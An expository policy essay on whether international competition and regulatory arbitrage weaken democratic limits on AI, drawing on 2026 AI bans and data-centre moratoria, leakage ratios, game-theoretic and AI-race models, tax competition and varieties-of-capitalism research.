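# International competition and jurisdictional defection as limits on democratic brakes on AI

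## Democratic brakes on AI and how restraint can leak across borders

International competition limits how far any one country can restrain artificial intelligence (AI) on its own. A parliament can ban hospitals from letting software choose treatments, and a city can refuse a building permit for a data centre to run it, but neither has authority in other jurisdictions. Firms can move to a place with looser rules, and customers can buy from there. Jurisdictional defection means that a government permits what others restrict, or that a firm moves to a place that permits it. People who study AI policy disagree about how much these pressures weaken a country's restrictions.

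Delegation to AI means letting an AI system make decisions, carry them out or do other work that people did before. A democratic brake is a limit on delegation that comes from voters, legislatures, courts, regulators, unions or organised protest. A company's own choice to keep people in charge is not a democratic brake, because the company can reverse it at any time.

### Four brakes in practice

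One democratic brake on AI is the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which forbids licensed therapists to let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. A therapist must review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Therapists may still use AI to book appointments, process bills and keep client records. The state's professional regulator presented the law as protection for patients in *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025). *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as having bans by November 2026.

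Regulators can act without a new law. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo can return once it proves that its cars handle construction zones and emergency scenes safely. Until then, it plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

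Unions get limits on AI by trading for them. *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reports that US screen actors ratified a four-year contract with the studios and streaming services in June 2026, with more than 90% of votes in favour and about 19% of eligible members voting. Under the contract, producers may use AI performers only where these bring "significant additional value" over a live actor or that actor's digital avatar (*SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*). The union expects this wording, together with an arbitration clause, to confine AI replicas to a handful of edge cases, but it is unclear how arbitrators will interpret "significant". The limit also lasts only for the term of the contract. Contracts in this industry usually last three years, and SAG-AFTRA explains in *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale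 Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) that the employers asked for a fourth year and had to offer members enough in return.

Local protest has mostly targeted data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI systems run. When a developer proposed a 20-megawatt data centre beside the Connecticut River in Holyoke, Massachusetts, residents opposed it for weeks and then packed the council chamber to cheer a citywide ban (Gelinas, 2026, *Holyoke first in state to ban development of AI data centers*). By August 2026, most US states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). By November 4, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres, and 46 of the results favoured tighter control (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

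A data-centre ban is an indirect brake, however. It limits computing capacity in one place but does not restrict the decisions AI might make there, so a town that turns a data centre away can go on using AI as before. The objections Greenwood lists are about electricity, water, noise and emissions.

### Why some people expect resistance

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over economies, states and cultures as AI replaces human participation in them. It can happen without a machine suddenly seizing power. For instance, a government that no longer depends on its citizens' labour has less reason to represent them.

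Some people expect the public to stop AI before it goes far, because the public already dislikes where it is heading. *Artificial Debates* calls this a "textbook setup for a populist backlash". People worry about AI, distrust the companies that make it and think that only the wealthy profit from it. They want their government to regulate AI but doubt that it will. The essay cites a survey by the US pollster Pew in which 47% of AI experts but only 11% of the public were more excited than concerned about AI. The experts were also more likely to expect AI to benefit them personally (76% against 24%). Writers on AI governance have tended to imagine a backlash in which people demand checks and sensible policymakers supply them, which the essay considers tame by the standards of democratic politics.

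The ballot results on data centres support this expectation in one field, though much has to happen before worry in a survey becomes law. A backlash also works through national and local institutions, and those who doubt it will be enough argue that rivalry between states would weaken it.

### Four ways round a brake

Activity can escape restriction in four ways: the firm moves abroad, customers buy from abroad, foreign rivals gain market share even though nobody moves, or legislators who fear one of these outcomes repeal the rule or never pass it.

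Regulatory arbitrage means arranging where or how a business operates so that weaker rules apply, as when a firm moves to escape a rule. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala compares AI developers to merchants who dodged a king's tax by docking a few miles further along the coast. He argues that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome might continue the same work somewhere with laxer rules. This account of the incentive is plausible, but Marwala names no developer that has done it.

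Customers can also get around a domestic limit by buying from abroad, which doesn't require any company to relocate. Climate policy has long distinguished between the two, as governments have worried that limits on carbon emissions at home will raise emissions elsewhere. ACT Wiki's *Carbon leakage*, a reference entry for corporate treasurers, separates European businesses that transfer production to countries with looser regulation from imports that replace European production. Software is even easier to import because it arrives over a network. The Illinois legislators anticipated this, and their act covers Internet-based AI that anyone offers as therapy "to the public in this State", wherever the supplier is. But it exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, so a resident who confides in a general-purpose chatbot may well be outside the ban. Even if the ban applied,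 the state would have to collect its fines from a company with no office there.

Ports show how rivals might gain from a restriction even when no business relocates, because a port cannot move. The contract that dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts agreed in 2025 bans fully automated terminals and equipment, defined as those "devoid of human interaction", for its six-year term (Supply Chain Dive, 2025). Port operators and shipping companies argue that US ports are falling behind more automated ones such as those in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore (Fortune, 2025). These companies want automation, however, and cargo bound for the US will not be unloaded in Rotterdam instead. But where customers can choose between suppliers, the restricted firm becomes slower or more expensive and loses orders to its competitors.

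Restraint in one country can also increase activity abroad by lowering prices. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' panel on climate science, notes that when some countries burn less fuel, the world price falls and others burn more. Similarly, if one country declines to buy AI chips, its rivals could buy them for less.

Fear of leakage can also stop a rule from being adopted. Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*, a brief from a Washington research institute, describes a policy that cuts emissions by 100 tons at home but raises them by 20 or 30 tons elsewhere. The environmental gain is still considerable, but a debate that focuses on the leakage can make the policy politically infeasible. When governments each weaken their rules for fear of losing business or power to the others, the result is a race to the bottom. This kind of fear is hard to prove from outside.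 Aton found governors and state lawmakers hesitant to follow New York's example on data centres, but such hesitation might come from fear of losing investment, from industry lobbying or simply from wanting the investment.

### The leakage rate

Leakage is a rise in the restricted activity elsewhere that is caused by a restriction at home. The IPCC expresses carbon leakage as a ratio, and the same ratio serves for AI:

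L = (increase elsewhere) ÷ (reduction at home)

net worldwide reduction = (1 − L) × (reduction at home)

If a country cuts some use of AI by 100 units and use abroad rises by 30 units as a result, L is 30 ÷ 100, or 0.3, and global use falls by 70 units. Global use would fall by the full 100 units if L were 0, and would not fall at all if L were 1, because the activity would only have moved abroad.

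L can also exceed 1, which means the restriction increases the total. The IPCC describes a model by the economist Babiker that gave carbon leakage rates between 25% and 130%, depending on the assumptions. The high rates came from assuming that energy-intensive industries have increasing returns to scale (a foreign plant produces more cheaply as it grows), that firms behave strategically, and that buyers treat products from different countries as identical. At 130%, a 100-ton cut at home raises world emissions by 30 tons. The IPCC thought such outcomes unlikely in practice, partly because much of the economy cannot move.

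The ratio is harder to apply to AI than to carbon, because a ton of carbon dioxide is the same everywhere and AI has no such unit. One could count decisions, hours of work or computing capacity, and the result depends on the choice. If Holyoke's developer builds the same 20 megawatts in another town because of the ban, L is 1 when measured in megawatts, but the ban may not have reduced the number of decisions delegated to AI at home. Even in climate policy, Resources for the Future warns against confusing the movement of production with the movement of carbon, since a factory that relocates may pollute more or less than before.

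Causation is also hard to establish. The numerator should include only the increase that the restriction causes, but production shifts for many reasons, including growing demand in other regions. When AI use is rising almost everywhere, a rise abroad after a restriction at home is, by itself, weak evidence that the restriction caused it.

The ratio also leaves out rules that legislators abandon for fear of competition. Such a rule produces no reduction at home and no increase abroad, so L can't be calculated, even though competition has undone the restraint completely. If a rule survives in weakened form, L can be reassuringly low even though the rule achieves less. The IPCC notes that most countries adjusted their climate policies to avoid driving industry away, through exemptions and special protection for the sectors at risk. Suppose the country in the example above likewise exempts the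 firms most likely to leave. It now cuts 40 units instead of 100, and 4 appear abroad. L has fallen from 0.3 to 0.1, but the net worldwide cut has shrunk from 70 units to 36.

### Local and worldwide aims

How much this leakage matters depends on the brake's purpose. A country may want to keep humans making the decisions in its own institutions, or it may want to limit the total amount of an activity worldwide, usually because the activity creates a danger that crosses borders.

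A local aim can succeed even at L = 1. Suppose a country requires human judges in its courts, and the ban leads every company whose software it turns away to make up exactly those lost sales in courts abroad. Courts worldwide delegate as much to software as before, but every defendant in that country still faces a human judge. The same reasoning applies to schools and to the Illinois therapy act, whose stated purpose is to safeguard people seeking therapy. The act governs only services offered within the state, so a chatbot that treats patients in Indiana does not reduce the protection it gives people in Illinois.

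A worldwide aim cannot succeed at L = 1. An AI system that can break into computer networks threatens the restraining country wherever it is built, so driving its developers abroad does not make that country safer and may increase the danger. Marwala worries about developers who leave a country that demands strict stress-testing for one with lax rules. In that case, the number of systems could stay the same while each became more dangerous.

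Real brakes often mix the two. In November 2026 Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on "mega data centers" within its city limits, though it had no applications for one. The mayor, Lauren McLean, spoke up for the city's residents and natural resources, but she also said, in remarks quoted by Greenwood, that such centres "don't belong anywhere in Idaho". If a developer now picks a site two counties away, the city will have protected its own land and power supply, but the mayor's wider aim will have failed.

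Limits on AI meant to protect local jobs can fail because the work can move abroad. Even if the studios fully honoured the actors' contract, the actors could lose work if audiences turned to films that foreign producers had made with synthetic performers. Rules that protect livelihoods often depend on customers' choices in this way, unlike rules about who can serve as a judge.

Gradual disempowerment involves both aims. A country that keeps people in charge of its ministries, courts and schools preserves its citizens' influence over those institutions, whatever other countries do. But this does nothing for people elsewhere, and if states that delegate more to AI grow richer and stronger as a result, the country's freedom to keep people in charge may come to depend on those states.

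## The case that international competition defeats national restraint

A country that keeps people in charge of its institutions may fall behind countries that don't, until it can no longer do so. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They expect AI to outcompete people in almost every role, including labour, decision-making and art. Organisations that replace people would then displace those that refuse. On this view, a national brake on AI delays the change at home and weakens the country that applies it.

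### Why those who resist would lose ground

The pressure begins with firms, because human checks make a company slower and more expensive than competitors that skip them. Training a human expert takes years, whereas a firm can copy an AI system for the cost of the computers that run it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind, perhaps so far that they can't compete at all.

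States put similar pressure on one another. A country that relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation might fall behind countries that give more power to AI. Suppose two countries regulate medicines equally well, but one uses AI to assess a new drug in a week while human officials in the other take a year. Drug companies would have a reason to launch in the faster country, and perhaps to move their research there. Voters in the slower country might still prefer human officials, but as the AI improved, the country would lose more by keeping them.

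Competition between states used to favour ordinary people. Kulveit and colleagues write that governments needed educated workers to compete economically and motivated soldiers to fight, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. If AI can do the work and the fighting, the same competition rewards governments for spending on AI instead. Citizens also lose some of their power to resist, because a strike does little harm to an employer that can replace the strikers with software.

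This argument is theoretical and includes no estimate of how large the disadvantage would be. The size matters because states survive failures that would close a firm. If two equal economies grow at 2% and 3% a year, the faster one is about a third larger after 30 years. The slower country has lost a good deal of relative power, but its economy has still grown by about 80%. The argument is much stronger for armed forces than for family courts, because a country that loses a war when its human commanders react too slowly may not survive.

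Competition also seems more likely to concentrate power among the leaders of the dominant states and AI companies than to disempower everyone. There are a few dozen such leaders, and they have little reason to compete so fiercely that they lose control themselves. If their AI systems were trustworthy, they could ask the systems to warn them before that happened, and so small a group might well agree to stop.

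That is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but voters still could. A president who no longer needed citizens' taxes or labour could stay powerful while elections and unions ceased to matter. The objection does suggest that leaders could choose restraint if they wanted to, and their choice would then depend largely on what each expects the others to do.

### A game between two countries

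Game theory makes this problem precise. Suppose countries A and B each choose whether to restrain delegation to AI or to delegate freely, without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

| | B restrains | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A delegates** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B restrains, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by restraining. If B delegates, A gets 1 by delegating and 0 by restraining. A therefore does better to delegate whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both delegate and get 1 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. Even if a spy assured A that B was going to restrain, A would still delegate to get the 4.

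Now suppose delegating against a restrained rival is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the lead it brings doesn't make up for the loss of human control at home.

| | B restrains | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A delegates** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an assurance game, in which each country prefers mutual restraint if it is sure of the other. If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and only 2 by delegating. But if B delegates, A still does better to delegate. Let p be the probability, in A's estimate, that B will restrain. A's expected payoffs are:

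restrain: 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p

delegate: 2p + 1(1 − p) = p + 1

So A restrains when p is greater than 1/2, and delegates when it is lower.

The two games require different remedies. In the assurance game, information can be enough, because a country has no reason to delegate once inspectors show it that the other is holding back. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs have to change. A penalty of 2 for delegating while the other country restrains would reduce the payoff of 4 to 2, which turns the first table into the second.

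Restraint can also hold if the countries play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Suppose each responds to a betrayal by delegating permanently. A country that betrays the other gains 1 immediately (4 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Neither country then gains overall from betrayal, as long as each values the next round at least a third as much as the present one.

Countries that distrust each other delegate in an assurance game just as they would in a prisoner's dilemma, so an observer can't tell from behaviour alone which game they are in. Restraint has the worst prospects in a prisoner's dilemma that is settled in a single round, because nobody gets a chance to punish a betrayal.

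### A race to build the first powerful AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a contest of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams race to build the first AI, which will be so powerful that only the winner matters. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

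A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If another team wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity and ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worthwhile if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, so the leader keeps its place only if:

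s ≤ Δ/e

A large lead pays for safety. If Δ is at least as large as e, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

With a small lead, restraint by one side can backfire. If Δ is 0.3 and e is 0.6, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.5 and stay ahead, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. If its legislature then requires 0.7, the follower can win with any safety level below 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises to just over 60%. The law has increased the danger worldwide, as a restriction does when its leakage rate is above 1.

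The chance of disaster also depends on the conditions of the race. These figures average over all the capabilities that chance might assign to the teams:

| Conditions | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1, all capabilities known | 67% |
| The same, but with five teams | 83% |
| The same, but with e = 0.5 | 42% |
| The same, but with μ = 4 | 23% |
| The same, but no team knows any capability, even its own | 50% |

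*Racing to the Precipice* concludes that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when risk-taking counts for more than skill. Extra teams tend to narrow the gap between the top two, and greater enmity makes the follower keener to overtake. When skill counts for more (a higher μ), the leader is more often far enough ahead to be careful.

Teams that know they are nearly level in the race abandon almost all their precautions, whereas teams that know nothing about their relative positions keep a moderate level. Information made restraint easier in the assurance game because inspectors reveal whether a rival is holding back, but teams in the race learn how close the rival is. An inspection scheme could therefore do harm if it exposed each side's capabilities while checking its restraint.

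The model's most questionable assumption is that the first AI determines the whole outcome. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, quotes a JPMorgan analysis of Chinese models released in summer 2026. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to the best US models, and anyone could download them free. So far, then, being first has not let a developer keep a capability to itself for long. If that continues, the countries will compete over many rounds, and the threat of retaliation can support restraint. A system that could disable a rival's defences would be closer to what the model describes.

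### Competition for investment

Jurisdictions that want the same investment can undercut one another even when they are not hostile. In a 1986 model by the economists George Zodrow and Peter Mieszkowski, many small jurisdictions share a fixed stock of capital, which moves freely to wherever it earns the most after tax. Each jurisdiction taxes the capital within its borders to pay for local services, and some of that capital leaves if it raises its rate. Because it counts this loss but ignores its neighbours' gain, it sets a lower tax and provides fewer services than its residents would choose if all jurisdictions acted together.

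Suppose a county taxes $1 billion of data-centre equipment at 2% and collects $20 million. It raises the rate to 3%, and $200 million of equipment moves to the next county, which also charges 2%. The first county now collects $24 million, a gain of $4 million, and the neighbour gains another $4 million. Together the counties collect $8 million more, but the first county's officials count only their own county's half when they decide whether the increase is worthwhile.

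More generally, if a 1% rise in the tax drives away ε per cent of the local capital, then raising one more dollar costs local residents:

1 ÷ (1 − ε) dollars

At ε = 0.2, the cost is $1.25. If every jurisdiction raised its tax together, the cost would be $1, because capital could not avoid the increase by moving.

A rule that makes AI more expensive to run works much like a tax. A state that requires human review, or cleaner power for data centres, bears the whole loss of any investment that leaves, even if the country loses nothing. But the theory implies that brakes will be too weak, not that there will be none, because a jurisdiction stops cutting its tax once the services it gives up are worth more than the capital it attracts.

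For years American states offered tax breaks to attract data centres, as the theory predicts. But ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) describes state lawmakers introducing restrictions at a record pace. In Pennsylvania, developers who want state permits must now make binding commitments on energy affordability and environmental protection. Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model assumes that jurisdictions always want more capital, but residents who expect higher electricity bills and constant noise may be glad if a data centre goes to a neighbouring jurisdiction instead.

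### The argument from China in US politics

Senior US officials now use the competition argument against proposals to slow AI. At an event in early September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", ChinaTechNews reported. President Trump has issued similar warnings, mostly aimed at people who want to slow AI or limit data centres. He accepts that AI needs some regulation but doesn't specify any, and he doesn't want to give up the US lead, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

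House Speaker Mike Johnson used this argument against a moratorium on AI development, saying it would lose the country its edge over China and endanger every American family. According to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he also rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI. He thought companies could regulate themselves and slow down if they wanted to. That exception is odd, because if a law that slows American companies gives China the lead, a voluntary slowdown would too.

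Both men accept some limits. Johnson told Reuters that he favoured independent auditors and transparency from AI developers. Bessent insists that AI companies remain responsible for what they build and, according to Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026), refuses to let government absolve them. In November he said that the US and China would discuss how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgment in command. The two countries had also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

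Bessent thinks that even these talks depend on the US lead. In June he said China was willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead" (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). The race model offers his view some support, since a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions. But the lead improves safety only if the leader gives up some of it to take those precautions, and ChinaTechNews reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the lead.

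The claim that nothing else would matter if China won also changes the two-country game. In the assurance game, a country that restrains itself while its rival delegates gets a payoff of 0, so it needs to be more than 50% sure that its rival will also hold back before it does so itself. If the payoff for being left behind is −97 instead, it needs to be about 99% sure. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint may therefore still race if each thinks losing would be a catastrophe.

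Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, talks like a player in an assurance game. He called on AI companies to slow down, then told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused. The Chinese telecoms analyst Ma Jihua thinks American companies want the payoff of 4 in the prisoner's dilemma. He told Qi that they "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Whether or not Ma is right, such suspicion lowers p and makes restraint less likely.

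In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base the case on national security. No world government protects states from one another, so each tries to preserve its power relative to its rivals. AI could change the balance of power because a country with enough advanced chips could run a large workforce of AI agents, whatever the size of its population. AI might also produce weapons that leave a rival defenceless. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect a country's strength to depend partly on how successfully it adopts AI, and they don't think voluntary pauses by industry can stop the race. Voters also have less influence over an issue that governments treat as a matter of survival.

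Yet Hendrycks and colleagues don't recommend an unlimited race. They argue that any state that tried to dominate the others through AI would provoke sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on its data centres, and that the fear of sabotage can hold states back. They also want people to keep meaningful control over military command systems that use AI. On this account, restraint comes from foreign threats and military planners, with little role for a democratic brake.

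In PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), Senator Mark Warner of Virginia argues that the country can adopt safety rules without losing the race. Belmore (2026), in *Warner says AI safety can't wait*, reports that he plans to ask the Senate to pass a bill requiring safety tests before companies release new models. In the race model, a rule like this doesn't change the winner if it delays the leader by less than its lead. A lead of several months would survive a two-week test but not a two-year moratorium.

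How much room the US has is uncertain. The 2026 Stanford AI Index, which Qi cites, put the overall performance gap between the best US and Chinese models at 2.7%, but a performance gap doesn't translate directly into months of lead. Warner could be right about tests even if Johnson is right about a moratorium.

### What the case needs to be true

Competition can defeat a national brake only if the brake puts the country at a serious disadvantage. Institutions that delegate to AI must far outperform those that keep people in charge, even after counting the AI's mistakes and the effort of correcting them. If human review adds a day to a decision that takes a month, few countries will lose much by insisting on it.

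Foreign rivals must also be able to benefit from the delay. A slow weapons programme gives a rival time to catch up, but families don't turn to a foreign court when a custody hearing is slow. Where customers and firms can leave, enough of them must do so to outweigh the attraction of the restricted country's market.

The argument also depends on rivals continuing to delegate to AI while the country holds back. Their leaders may fear losing control too, or their voters may want similar limits. Whether rivals exploit another country's restraint is an empirical question. If they would hold back once they were sure others were doing the same, verification might be enough to sustain restraint.

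For competition to defeat national restraint, a country must fall far enough behind its rivals that it gives up its restrictions, since a democracy can knowingly accept slower growth in exchange for keeping human judges or teachers. This must also happen before governments can change the incentives by agreeing on limits with their rivals or setting conditions on what those rivals may sell to them.

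## The case that countries can keep different institutions under global competition

Rich countries have traded with one another for decades while keeping different institutions. A German machine builder typically trains apprentices and negotiates with an elected council of its workers. Its American competitor hires and dismisses people much more freely, yet the two sell to the same customers. If competition always put more restricted firms at a disadvantage, the German arrangements should have disappeared long ago.

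Hall and Soskice argue in *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism* (2001) that countries can keep different institutions because firms benefit from them. Rules that look like a burden can help a firm do things that its foreign rivals find difficult, which gives the firm a reason to defend those rules. A limit on delegation to AI could last for the same reason if the firms subject to it gained enough from it.

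### Two ways of running a market economy

Every firm depends on other people's cooperation. It needs workers with the right skills, investors who will lend to it and suppliers who deliver. In what Hall and Soskice call a liberal market economy, firms get this cooperation mostly through competitive markets, formal contracts and orders from managers. In a coordinated market economy, they rely more on long relationships, and strong business associations and unions make it costly to break a promise. The US and Germany are the standard examples:

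| Sphere | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial relations | Most firms settle pay with individual workers | Unions and employers' associations negotiate pay for whole industries |
| Training | Schools and colleges teach general skills | Firms run apprenticeships in the skills of their industry, and unions and associations supervise them |
| Corporate governance | Investors watch current profits and the share price, and hostile takeovers are a real threat | Investors learn about firms through business networks and can wait longer for a return |
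| Relations between firms | Firms buy licences and hire away each other's engineers | Firms do research together and agree on technical standards |
| Relations with employees | Top managers decide alone | Managers seek agreement, and works councils have a say over layoffs and working conditions |

Hall and Soskice also count Britain, Ireland, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as liberal. Their coordinated group includes Japan, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries, while France, Italy and Spain fall in between. Neither group has consistently grown faster. The coordinated economies averaged 5.1% growth a year from 1961 to 1973, against 4.3% for the liberal ones, but from 1985 to 1998 the liberal economies averaged 3.2%, against 2.3% for the coordinated ones.

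Firms in the two groups also react differently to the same shock. When a rising currency made exports more expensive, British firms tended to raise their prices abroad to protect their profits. German firms held their prices and accepted lower profits to keep their customers. British firms could lay off workers if sales fell, but they couldn't easily explain a bad year to their shareholders. German firms found it easier to explain a bad year than to lay off workers.

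### Why one institution raises the return on another

Two institutions are complementary if the presence of one raises the return on the other. Take an apprentice who could spend three years learning to build a specialised machine. The skill is worth little outside that industry, so the training is worthwhile only if the apprentice expects a secure job. The firm can promise one only if it can keep its staff through a recession, which requires investors who will tolerate a year or two of poor profits. To distinguish a sound firm in a bad year from a failing one, those investors need information, which they get from the firm's suppliers, partners and industry association.

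The firm also takes a risk, because a rival could hire the worker away after the firm has paid for the training. Industry-wide pay makes this harder, since the rival can't easily offer more for the same skill. A trained worker with a secure job can suggest a better way of making a part without fearing that somebody will be laid off as a result.

The American institutions fit together too. Managers can cut staff quickly, which helps them respond to investors who want immediate profits. Workers who expect to change employers learn skills they can use elsewhere, and a new company can hire fifty such people in a month and dismiss them if its product fails.

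Mixing the two systems can therefore be worse than keeping either one. If Germany adopted American takeover rules and changed nothing else, the machine builder might have to dismiss skilled workers in its first bad year. Seeing this, fewer apprentices would invest in specialised skills.

Competition can also deepen national differences, because trade lets each economy specialise in what it does well. Hall and Soskice expect coordinated economies to be better at steadily improving existing products, such as engines and machine tools, and liberal ones to be better at developing new kinds of products, such as biotechnology and software. In European patent data covering thirty classes of technology, Germany's pattern of specialisation was almost the reverse of the American one in both 1983–84 and 1993–94. But this compares only two countries, and the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor later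 found that the wider evidence on innovation depended heavily on including the US.

Firms can also put each activity where the institutions suit it. Hall and Soskice mention Nissan's design facilities in California and General Motors' decision to put an engine plant in Düsseldorf rather than Spain. A firm that makes such a move may be accepting stricter rules to get the skilled workforce that comes with them, even though the move looks like regulatory arbitrage.

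The theory doesn't cover every restriction, and Hall and Soskice accept that some institutions merely enrich the people they protect or make the economy less efficient. Employers may support a rule that makes workers more willing to share what they know, but a rule that only adds cost still faces the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Testing the theory on growth

In *Varieties of Capitalism and Institutional Complementarities in the Political Economy* (2009), Hall and Gingerich tested the idea on 20 rich countries from 1971 to 1997. They scored each country from 0 to 1 on corporate governance (here called C) and labour relations (L). C draws on shareholders' rights, the spread of ownership and the size of the stock market, and L draws on wage bargaining and how often workers change jobs. The US scores 0 on both because it relies most on markets, and Austria scores 1 on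 both.

They then estimated how the scores relate to growth in income per person, allowing for starting wealth, inflation, world demand and other influences. With those influences at their average values, one of their models gives:

growth = 2.99 − 2.38C − 1.78L + 4.00CL

The last term measures complementarity. The four extreme combinations come out as follows, in per cent a year:

| | Market-based corporate governance (C = 0) | Coordinated corporate governance (C = 1) |
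|---|---|---|
| **Market-based labour relations (L = 0)** | 2.99 | 0.61 |
| **Coordinated labour relations (L = 1)** | 1.21 | 2.83 |

The effect of raising C is −2.38 + 4.00L, so more coordination in corporate governance helps growth only where L is above about 0.6. Germany, with L at 0.92 and C at 0.95, has a predicted growth rate of about 2.6%. If it switched to American corporate governance and kept its labour relations unchanged, its predicted growth rate would fall to about 1.4%.

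These figures are more precise than the data can support. No country in the sample was near the two mixed corners of the table, so the low growth rates there are extrapolations. The scores also stay fixed for the whole period, so the 538 yearly observations contain only 20 different sets of institutions. Hall and Gingerich call their results remarkably robust, and the complementarity term stayed positive whichever doubtful cases they removed. But in one version of the model, it lost statistical significance when they left out either Denmark or Italy.

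Etzerodt and Eriksen (2017), in *Varieties of Capitalism and Varieties of Welfare State Capitalism*, retested the claim that pure types grow faster than mixed ones, using different measures for 17 countries from 1974 to 2009. They found only partial support, though it became stronger when they added the welfare state. Coordinated economies did better with generous benefits, which make it safer to learn a specialised skill, and liberal economies did better with modest ones.

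Hall and Gingerich also checked whether the two groups converged between the 1980s and the 1990s or early 2000s. The share of workers under a collective agreement fell from 58% to 48% in liberal economies, but only from 76% to 75% in coordinated ones. Income inequality also rose faster in the liberal group. But the gap in stock-market size nearly halved, as stock markets grew from 28% to 69% of national income in coordinated economies and from 47% to 79% in liberal ones. That matters because secure jobs in the German system depend on patient investors.

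### Whether open economies cut welfare and taxes

Welfare states offer a longer record of national differences under competition. Some scholars expect governments in open economies to cut taxes and spending to keep capital from leaving. Others expect them to spend more, because voters exposed to foreign competition want protection from its risks.

Most research up to the early 2000s favoured the second view or found no clear effect. In *Globalization, government spending and taxation in the OECD* (2001), Geoffrey Garrett and Deborah Mitchell examined the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They measured openness by total trade, imports from low-wage countries, foreign investment and financial integration, and compared it with public spending and with taxes on capital and labour. They found that more trade tended to go with less spending, but that there was no general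 race to the bottom. Duane Swank, who also studied rich democracies, put more weight on domestic institutions. He argued that welfare states held up better where voting systems, unions and centralised government gave supporters of the welfare state influence.

Busemeyer (2009), in *From myth to reality*, thinks that many of these studies were wrong to compare countries at one moment, because the effect of globalisation should appear when a country becomes more open. Small open countries such as Sweden have long had large welfare states, so such comparisons make openness appear to increase public spending. Dani Rodrik, an economist at Harvard, had already found that openness went with higher spending across more than 100 countries, but that increases in openness went with lower spending within OECD countries. Busemeyer extended the data into the 2000s, looked at changes instead of levels,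 and found a clearly negative relationship between openness and spending.

Between 1980 and 2003, public social spending grew from 21% to 25% of national income in the coordinated economies and from 15% to 18% in the liberal ones, according to Hall and Gingerich. Ageing populations and unemployment pushed it up. Busemeyer's finding of a negative relationship between openness and spending implies that spending would have grown more if these economies had opened less.

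Corporate tax rates show the pressure more clearly. The average rate in OECD countries fell from close to 50% in the early 1980s to about half that by the early 2020s. Michael Devereux and two other economists estimated in 2008 that when other countries cut their rates by 10 percentage points on average, a government cut its own by about 7. This fits Zodrow and Mieszkowski's theory of tax competition.

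Even as governments cut rates, corporate tax revenue rose from a little over 2% of national income around 1980 to about 3% in the 2010s. Governments removed many deductions at the same time, and a 25% tax on all profits raises as much as a 50% tax on half of them. More businesses also became companies, and profits grew.

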